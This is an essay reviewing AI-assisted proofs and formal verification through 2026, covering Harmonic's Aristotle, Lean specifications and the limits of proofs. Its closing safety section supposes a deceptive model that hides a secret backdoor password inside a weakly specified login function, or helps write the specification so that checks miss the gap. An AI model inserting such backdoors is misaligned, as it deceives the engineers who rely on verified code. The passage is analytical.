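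So people managed the search, and by OpenAI's account the agents did the mathematics. The agents built on an approach that Diego Córdoba had developed with Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba told Scientific American that "we're a little bit in shock". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were building on the same approach, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that Lean played a major role in both projects. Buckmaster and Alpöge dispute the credit with OpenAI, which denies having seen their unpublished work but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

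This fits Tenev's view that AI is good at absorbing the literature and applying known tricks to new problems. Buckmaster called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in a statement quoted in De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* (2026). Tenev had also compared mathematics to chess, but he expected people and AI to work well together first, perhaps for a long time.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, produced with heavy use of AI, that the equations can break down with no outside force. Tao (2026) outlined the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at successive scales, then used rigorous estimates to turn the approximation into an exact solution. The proof also has a Lean version. Tao found the written proof technically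 readable but thought it needed proper exposition.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. As recently as August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported a failed attempt, in which Claude instead improved a known bound on a related problem.

The November proof also covers a generalization of the hypothesis. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that, according to Alpöge, the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Achim's thought experiment had come true in three years instead of ten, with a proof two and a half times as long as the one he imagined.

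People did more here than in OpenAI's project. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof's conclusion was exactly Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. This showed that the formal statement was the right one. Several checkers then accepted the exported proof, including Lean's kernel and programs that outsiders had written in other languages. Two of the checkers came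 with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof. This strongly supports what Tenev had said about checking time.

Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a prose proof the same day, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems. The episode is awkward for both sides of the argument, because months of expert reading hadn't settled whether the draft was right, but AI models found apparent faults in the prose without Lean. The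 models can't yet certify that a long prose proof has no faults.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not adopted Tenev's idea that a Lean certificate makes human review unnecessary. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute still lists the Riemann hypothesis as active, as MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out.

### Forecasts and outcomes

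| Forecast | Who and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI attempts the Riemann hypothesis in ten years and writes 100,000 pages | Achim, recalling a 2023 thought experiment | Proof in three years, over 250,000 pages |
| Harmonic wins the IMO in 2024 ("maybe") | Tenev, 2024 | Gold-level score in July 2025 |
| Models reach the 99.99th percentile in mathematics within a year | Tenev, 2024 | Right for the general public, given the olympiad scores; doubtful for mathematicians |
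| AI rivals Terence Tao in "a couple of years" | Tenev, 2024 | No agreed test, but AI solved Navier–Stokes two years later |
| Navier–Stokes in 2026 ("might be") | Tenev, 2024 | Right: 8 September 2026 |
| People and AI solve a Millennium problem together in 2028 | Tenev, 2024 | Riemann hypothesis, 20 November 2026 |
| AI solves one without human help in 2029 | Tenev, 2024 | September 2026, if managing the agents doesn't count as help |
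| Riemann hypothesis in 2029 | Tenev, 2024 | 20 November 2026 |
| Superintelligence after "another 10X" | Tenev, July 2025 | Untestable without a unit or a date |
| First Millennium problem in 2027 or 2028 | Summation show notes, March 2026; speaker unnamed | 8 September 2026 |

Tenev was too optimistic about his own company and mostly too cautious about the field. Several rows of the table depend on the same two events, so the record is thinner than it looks. His best forecast, Navier–Stokes in 2026, was also one of his most hedged. Still, most people in 2024 would have called his dates for the Millennium problems reckless, and the dates that missed were late by two or three years.

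### Did mathematics need a specialist?

Harmonic had bet on a system built for mathematics, but general-purpose models from much larger companies solved the famous problems first. They also overtook Harmonic at autoformalization. In February Tenev had said he knew of no competitor as good at it, and Achim had credited Aristotle with a "phase transition" that let mathematicians turn whole papers into Lean. But GPT-6 Astra formalized OpenAI's proof, and Anthropic reported that Claude had taken 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

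The autumn's results show that a specialist model isn't necessary, but one could still be cheaper, and that is Harmonic's remaining defence. Achim said the company was "punching well above our weight" at the olympiad for the resources it had, and OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) in solving Navier–Stokes. Nobody has compared the two approaches on an equal budget.

These results also went against Tenev's expectation about who would make the discoveries, because the AI labs are ahead, at least on the Millennium problems. He had called a future in which the labs make all the discoveries "rather dystopian and less likely" than one in which millions of people use the tools independently. Achim said Harmonic had opened Aristotle to the public so that mathematicians, not the company, would decide which problems mattered. OpenAI instead picked the problems itself, ran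 an unreleased model on them in-house and announced the result. Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, also used an internal model for the Riemann proof.

### Is Lean the most interpretable output?

The results supported the case for formal proof much more than the case for a specialist. OpenAI's proof, the unforced Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann proof all came with Lean versions, and for the Riemann hypothesis the Lean version was the only proof available to check. This supports Achim's narrower claim that mathematics won't go back to being purely informal. It doesn't show that AI should search for proofs in Lean, as Aristotle did at the olympiad, since OpenAI's agents found their proof before another model formalized it.

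With that order of work, the written proof may not match the Lean proof. Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show such a mismatch in OpenAI's work. The theorem still stands, because the kernel checked a complete argument for it, but a mathematician who studies the written proof is learning a different argument from the one the kernel accepted.

Achim might answer that people can read the Lean instead. He told Labenz that "there's no more interpretable way to output math than in Lean", because a reader who doesn't understand a step can keep clicking through to the definitions behind it. He was right about individual steps, since a Lean file leaves none out, which can't be guaranteed of a long prose proof. But understanding a proof also means knowing why the strategy works and which few ideas it depends on, and 175,187 files of correct steps don't supply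 that. When Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well mathematicians had "digested" them, the Lean-only proof came last. Lean has dealt with only one of the two reasons Achim's thought experiment gave for throwing away the 100,000 pages.

Lean does seem to make a proof easier to digest. The day after the release, Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 164-page guide for human readers written with the help of three AI systems, and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. The guide lists the published results that the Lean code uses. But it only reduces the argument's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

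This matters because a famous problem is often worth more for the methods people develop while solving it than for the answer. Tao (2026) made that point about Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work, so the answer would change little for them, and a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He was somewhat more hopeful about the Riemann proof, since mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge questions.

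## 2024 to 2026: extending verified reasoning to software, science and safety

Mathematicians want a proof to explain something, so 17 million lines of correct Lean can disappoint them. Software users mostly want the software to work, so they would accept a proof that nobody can follow as long as a computer had checked it.

On Training Data, Sequoia Capital's podcast, Tenev forecast in 2024 that "the vast majority of software written will be verified and provably correct" in 5 to 10 years (2029 to 2034), if AI kept improving as it had been. He said verification was impractical because it needed specialists, but as AI pushed the cost of writing software towards zero, the cost of verified software would follow. Engineers would then spend less time reviewing code and more time agreeing on what it should do. Achim shared the hope but gave no date.

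Tenev was right about the need for specialists. *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle in nuclear control systems, where engineers have known for decades that formal methods are powerful but usually require rare and often expensive skills.

By February 2026 Tenev had a second reason. On The Cognitive Revolution, he pointed out that the team behind the coding tool Cursor had used AI to generate a web browser of about 1.5 million lines, and asked who would read it all for bugs and security holes. This applied his argument about unreadable proofs to code. He also doubted that AI would keep writing Python and Java, since people designed those languages to be readable. Achim said it would be amazing if everyone wrote in Lean, "but we'll see".

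Tenev expected verification to begin with mission-critical systems, where bugs have the worst consequences and experts already write proofs in what he called an "artisanal" way. AI would first speed up their work, then spread to everyone else as "formal vibe coding". Achim had named similar customers in November 2025, when he mentioned demand from the automotive and aerospace industries in *Robinhood CEO’s math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion*.

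The best evidence so far that AI reduces the work of verification comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. In the process, it found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is more than any team of specialists would have written by hand.

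But a library with proved security properties isn't necessarily "provably correct", and Tenev's forecast depends on how much must be proved about a program. When a program in a strictly typed language compiles, the compiler has already completed a small proof that each function receives the kind of input it expects. By that standard, a great deal of software was verified before Harmonic existed. A full proof of correctness would cover everything the program is supposed to do, which somebody has to write down first.

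### Specifying a sorting function

The list of properties that a program must have is its specification. Take a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. An obvious specification is that the output must be in ascending order. Here is a Lean program that meets it, with the proof:

```
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (badSort xs) :=
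  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that, for any input, no entry in the output is larger than a later one. An empty list has no entries to be out of order, so the proof succeeds and the program is verified, even though it is useless.

Adding conditions helps, but it is easy to stop too early:

| Specification | A wrong output it allows for the input [3, 1, 3] |
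|---|---|
| Ascending order | [ ] |
| Ascending order and the same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order, the same length and the same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| Ascending order and a rearrangement of the input | None |

The last row in Lean is:

```
def Sorts (s : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (s xs) ∧ List.Perm (s xs) xs
```

The new condition, `List.Perm`, requires every value to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. A list of numbers has only one ascending rearrangement, so any output that meets this condition and is in ascending order must be correct.

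A bad program can still meet the specification. For example, it could try every possible ordering until it reaches the right one, although 20 numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings. The specification also falls short if the entries are more than numbers. An exchange that sorts buy orders by price usually has to keep orders at the same price in the sequence in which they arrived, and the specification doesn't require that.

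Sorting is about as easy to specify as programming gets. Nobody has a two-line definition of a correct web browser.

### "Bug-free software"

Achim told Labenz that the kind of reasoning that worked for mathematics would "help take us to a bug-free software future". The title of the founders' March 2026 episode of Summation with Auren Hoffman also includes the phrase "the end of buggy software".

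Achim gave more modest examples. He said some users were checking whether two inputs to a cryptographic program could produce the same output, and suggested others might check whether any sequence of inputs could make an autopilot unstable. These checks are valuable, but each covers only one property, so an encryption program that never gives two messages the same output could still leak its key.

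Something like this happened with WPA2, then the standard protection for Wi-Fi. Researchers had proved the security of the exchange in which devices agree on a key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed how to break WPA2 by tricking a device into reinstalling a key it was already using. The proofs were sound and the key did stay secret, but nobody had required that a device install it only once.

A proof that a program is correct can also make a false assumption about the computer. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* included a proof that binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch pointed out that Bentley's program, like the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library, failed on lists of about a billion entries. Both programs added two positions to find the midpoint, and the sum could exceed the largest number the computer's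 integers could hold, which made it negative.

The same mismatch affects verification tools today. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Junior, 2026) examined programs for cheap industrial controllers. Existing tools prove these programs safe by assuming that integers have no upper limit, but the real devices use 16-bit numbers. If a program multiplies a sensor reading of 1,000 by 50, it should get 50,000. A signed 16-bit integer can't exceed 32,767, so the device stores −15,536 and a high-level alarm never sounds.

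Checking for overflow alone didn't solve the problem. On 123 real programs, the check found no genuine defects and raised 54 false alarms, which came from sensor readings that the hardware can't produce. Limiting the inputs to realistic values removed all 54. The genuine defects turned up in a separate, controlled set of programs, so the danger is real but was not common in the real programs tested.

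Some engineers also worry about whether what they have verified matches the software they run. Raft, a widely used method for keeping copies of data in agreement, already has formal proofs, but these don't cover every company's code for it. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), by Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne, describes using AI to help model two Raft libraries in production use. Padhye and Wayne then had to ask how anyone could know that the model matched the software.

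Testing finds many problems but never shows that none remain, whereas a proof can rule out every bug of a stated kind, on a stated model of the machine. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist, said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that the main difference is "how do you know when you're done". Barrett co-founded &Truth, a company that sells verification, so he has a reason to stress the difference, but he is right about it. Proof is a big improvement on testing, though its guarantee is much narrower than "bug-free".

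### C programs and chip designs

Harmonic had an early result in software by late 2025. Its *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported a score of 96.8% on a code verification benchmark and linked it to the company's founding hypothesis that mathematical ability would carry over to software. The score alone doesn't show how much of the result came from that transfer and how much from any direct training on code.

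On 27 October 2026 the company extended Aristotle to programs in C, which is used in many operating systems and devices, and to chip designs in Verilog. Both languages were designed for people, so the choice is slightly at odds with Tenev's remarks about Python and Java, but it lets Harmonic check code that engineers already have.

A compiler with no AI in it first translates the code into Lean, according to Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*. For C, it uses separation logic, a method for reasoning about which parts of memory a program touches. Engineers can write the required properties into the code as assertions or describe them in English, in which case Aristotle writes the Lean theorem. Aristotle then searches for a proof. Each property comes back as proved, with a list of assumptions; refuted, with a counterexample that the engineer can run; or unresolved.

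Harmonic claims on the page that "a result never rests on the AI being right". This is true of the proof, but not of a theorem that Aristotle translated from English.

The page's example also shows how much a specification can miss. Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014, let an attacker send a server a short message, claim it was long, and get back the message plus adjacent data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. Harmonic's example property is "The response is never longer than the request." Checking this property would have caught Heartbleed, but a server could satisfy it and still return another user's data.

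EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* also reports that Aristotle analyses code and suggests properties to test. This helps engineers who don't know where to start, but a property inferred from faulty code may specify the fault as intended behaviour.

Harmonic advertises two case studies. At the chip company Tensordyne, Aristotle found bugs that appear only 110,000 clock cycles into a design's operation. For LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic on large numbers, it produced code that ran 31–38% faster, with a proof that the code met the same specification. This second use of verification is less obvious. Engineers can let an AI rewrite delicate code aggressively if it has to prove that the new version still meets the specification.

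### What Aristotle proved at DIII-D

Reuters reported that Aristotle took four hours to rebuild part of the software that controls the reactor at the DIII-D National Fusion Facility in San Diego, given only a single research paper and a 254-word prompt (*Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, carried by KSL).

EconoTimes gives more detail, drawn from an abstract that staff at General Atomics, which runs DIII-D, wrote for an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop. Aristotle recreated C code that calculates the attachment fraction, a measure of how directly the plasma's exhaust strikes the machine's wall. It then generated a Verilog version, so that a reprogrammable chip could do the calculation faster, and proved on the first attempt that the two versions were bit-for-bit equivalent.

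On Harmonic's page, Mitchell Clark of DIII-D adds that Aristotle "verified the safety of the C code". Harmonic offers there to prove that C code has no undefined behaviour, which means operations whose result the language doesn't define, such as reading past the end of an array. Clark probably meant safety in this sense, which is much narrower than the safety of a fusion experiment.

Neither account describes a proof that the C code matched the research paper or the laboratory's existing program. If Aristotle had misread the paper, the Verilog version would have reproduced the mistake. The four hours therefore show how quickly Aristotle can turn a description into two consistent programs. Physicists still have to determine whether those programs compute the right quantity.

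A separate exercise is better evidence of practical value. Aristotle examined Verilog code that DIII-D was already using in a diagnostic system, which fires a laser into the plasma and measures the scattered light. It found several rare errors that staff estimated could have taken days to find by hand.

Reuters also wrote that researchers had recently used "the technology" to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which set off a global rush to install fixes. "The technology" could mean Aristotle, but it could equally mean AI in general, because the previous sentence ends by mentioning AI's growing use in detecting software flaws. Reuters doesn't name the researchers, and Harmonic's page doesn't list PHP among Aristotle's successes, so the bugs are not evidence of what Aristotle can do.

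Harmonic charges by usage but hasn't disclosed a price, according to EconoTimes. So its launch can't yet test the most important part of Tenev's forecast, that the cost of verified software will fall towards zero.

### How far the method reaches

Achim told Labenz that a system like Aristotle can work only where people agree on what counts as a valid sequence of reasoning steps, which in practice meant "anything that's quantitative and logical in nature". He was still unsure about the history essays he and Tenev had disagreed about in 2024.

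Labenz had asked Aristotle to prove that "all is love", and it had declined, calling the statement philosophical. Tenev said the first version would have built a theory around the claim and returned a correct proof that it was probably true, but Harmonic had since narrowed the product to steer people towards what it did best. He still wanted to go further, and could imagine Aristotle one day collecting news from the internet, stating the facts as axioms and checking claims against them.

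The "all is love" proof is a good argument for Achim's side. If a system can choose its own definitions of "all" and "love", a correct proof shows only that the conclusion follows from those definitions. Fact-checking has the same weakness. When two people disagree about a news story, they usually disagree about what happened, which Tenev's system would take as an axiom.

His other example is better. He wanted to know when he could next see a full solar eclipse from within 50 miles of Palo Alto, and said that AI models struggled because nobody had asked that exact question online. The premises are not in dispute, and the answer takes calculation. Many everyday questions are like that, so Aristotle could be useful well beyond mathematics even if it isn't used for history essays.

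On Training Data, Achim had praised his intellectual hero, Gottfried Leibniz, who in the late 1600s imagined a universal language for reasoning, a procedure for drawing conclusions in it and an encyclopedia to build on. Achim saw this as a prediction of Lean and mathlib. But Leibniz was more ambitious than Achim, and closer to Tenev, because he also hoped to settle philosophical disputes by calculation.

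### Theories of everything by 2030

Achim was bolder about science. Asked what Aristotle would be doing in 2030, he said that by then "we will have theoretical explanations for everything, basically". He argued that science advances through leaps of intellect and leaps of data, such as the one the microscope made possible, and that it now lacks people who can reason at the highest level. In his view, AI would remove that shortage for anything that can be expressed mathematically.

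Tenev acknowledged that "AI is not omniscient." He said there might be five theories that unify quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and physicists would need very high-energy experiments to choose between them. Science would again be short of data, and people would "have to wait a while" for the colliders.

That wait could be very long. Physicists generally expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than today's largest collider reaches. They already have rival approaches, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment that decides between them. So a shortage of data is already a large part of the problem in the field Achim chose as his example. Five complete and consistent theories would be a great achievement, but at least four of them would be wrong, so calling them "explanations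 for everything" is too generous. Tenev's hope in 2024 was more useful on this point, because he wanted AI to help devise the experiments as well.

Labenz also asked whether a system trained on formal reasoning could make a leap like Einstein's. Achim replied that Einstein had expressed his theory rigorously in existing mathematics, and that any future theory built on logical deductions could be written in Lean. This shows that Lean could express a new theory, but leaves open whether Aristotle would think of one.

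### Trust, safety and control

Achim thinks people often want to see inside an AI model to know whether they can trust it. He says Harmonic has "solved the trustworthiness question upfront by focusing on formally verified output". The company lets the model work in any way, provided that Lean can check the result, and will later look into how the model works.

This is a strong position when people have stated the theorem themselves, because even a deceptive model couldn't get a false proof past a sound kernel. But the proof shows only that the output meets the specification. It isn't evidence about the model's aims or about whether the request was wise. For example, a valid proof could show that a piece of ransomware encrypts every file on a disk.

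Software also gives a deceptive model more opportunities than mathematics does. Suppose the specification for a login function requires only that it accept the correct password. A function that also accepts a second, secret password would satisfy that specification. A hostile programmer would look for this gap, which an honest one would be unlikely to exploit. If the model also helps write the specification, checking the proof won't reveal the problem.

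In February Tenev made a different argument, that Harmonic was "not so worried" about safety because Aristotle's outputs were tightly constrained and it wasn't going to start sending requests to someone's Gmail account. He expected the first dangers of AI to resemble cybersecurity incidents, with autonomous models both creating security holes and exploiting them. He said Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected Aristotle to the outside world and its outputs were "not just Lean files", but until then it could learn from other companies' mistakes.

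Restricting what a system can do is a sensible precaution whatever the model's aims. But Lean files can still do harm, because Lean is a full programming language and a file can contain commands that run while Lean is checking it. Anyone who opens files from an untrusted source should isolate them from the rest of the computer.

The October expansion partly meets Tenev's own condition for being more concerned. Aristotle now produces C code and chip designs as well as Lean files, so its output can be used outside a proof checker, and DIII-D's example came from a plasma control system. But people still decide whether to install what Aristotle writes, and neither DIII-D nor Harmonic describes it as operating equipment.

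The expansion also brings Harmonic closer to the cybersecurity danger Tenev predicted. When Aristotle refutes a security property, it supplies an input that makes the program fail. A developer can use that input to fix the bug, but an attacker with the same source code could use it to start building an exploit. Anthropic says its main reason for pursuing verification is that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so Tenev's forecast has held up well.

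Tenev ended the February conversation by saying that "humans should be in charge and calling the shots". He linked this to giving people the tools instead of running them secretly in a laboratory. Earlier he had said he would like Aristotle to power a spacecraft, like a benevolent version of HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Achim agreed that a safe HAL sounded great. In the sequel, HAL's designer traces the killings to conflicting orders to report accurately to the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them. Verification might have exposed the contradiction, but only if somebody had written both orders into the specification.

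In 2024 Tenev expected engineers to keep control by deciding together what their code should do. Aristotle now suggests some of those requirements and translates others into Lean, so to keep that control engineers will have to read the theorems as well as the results.
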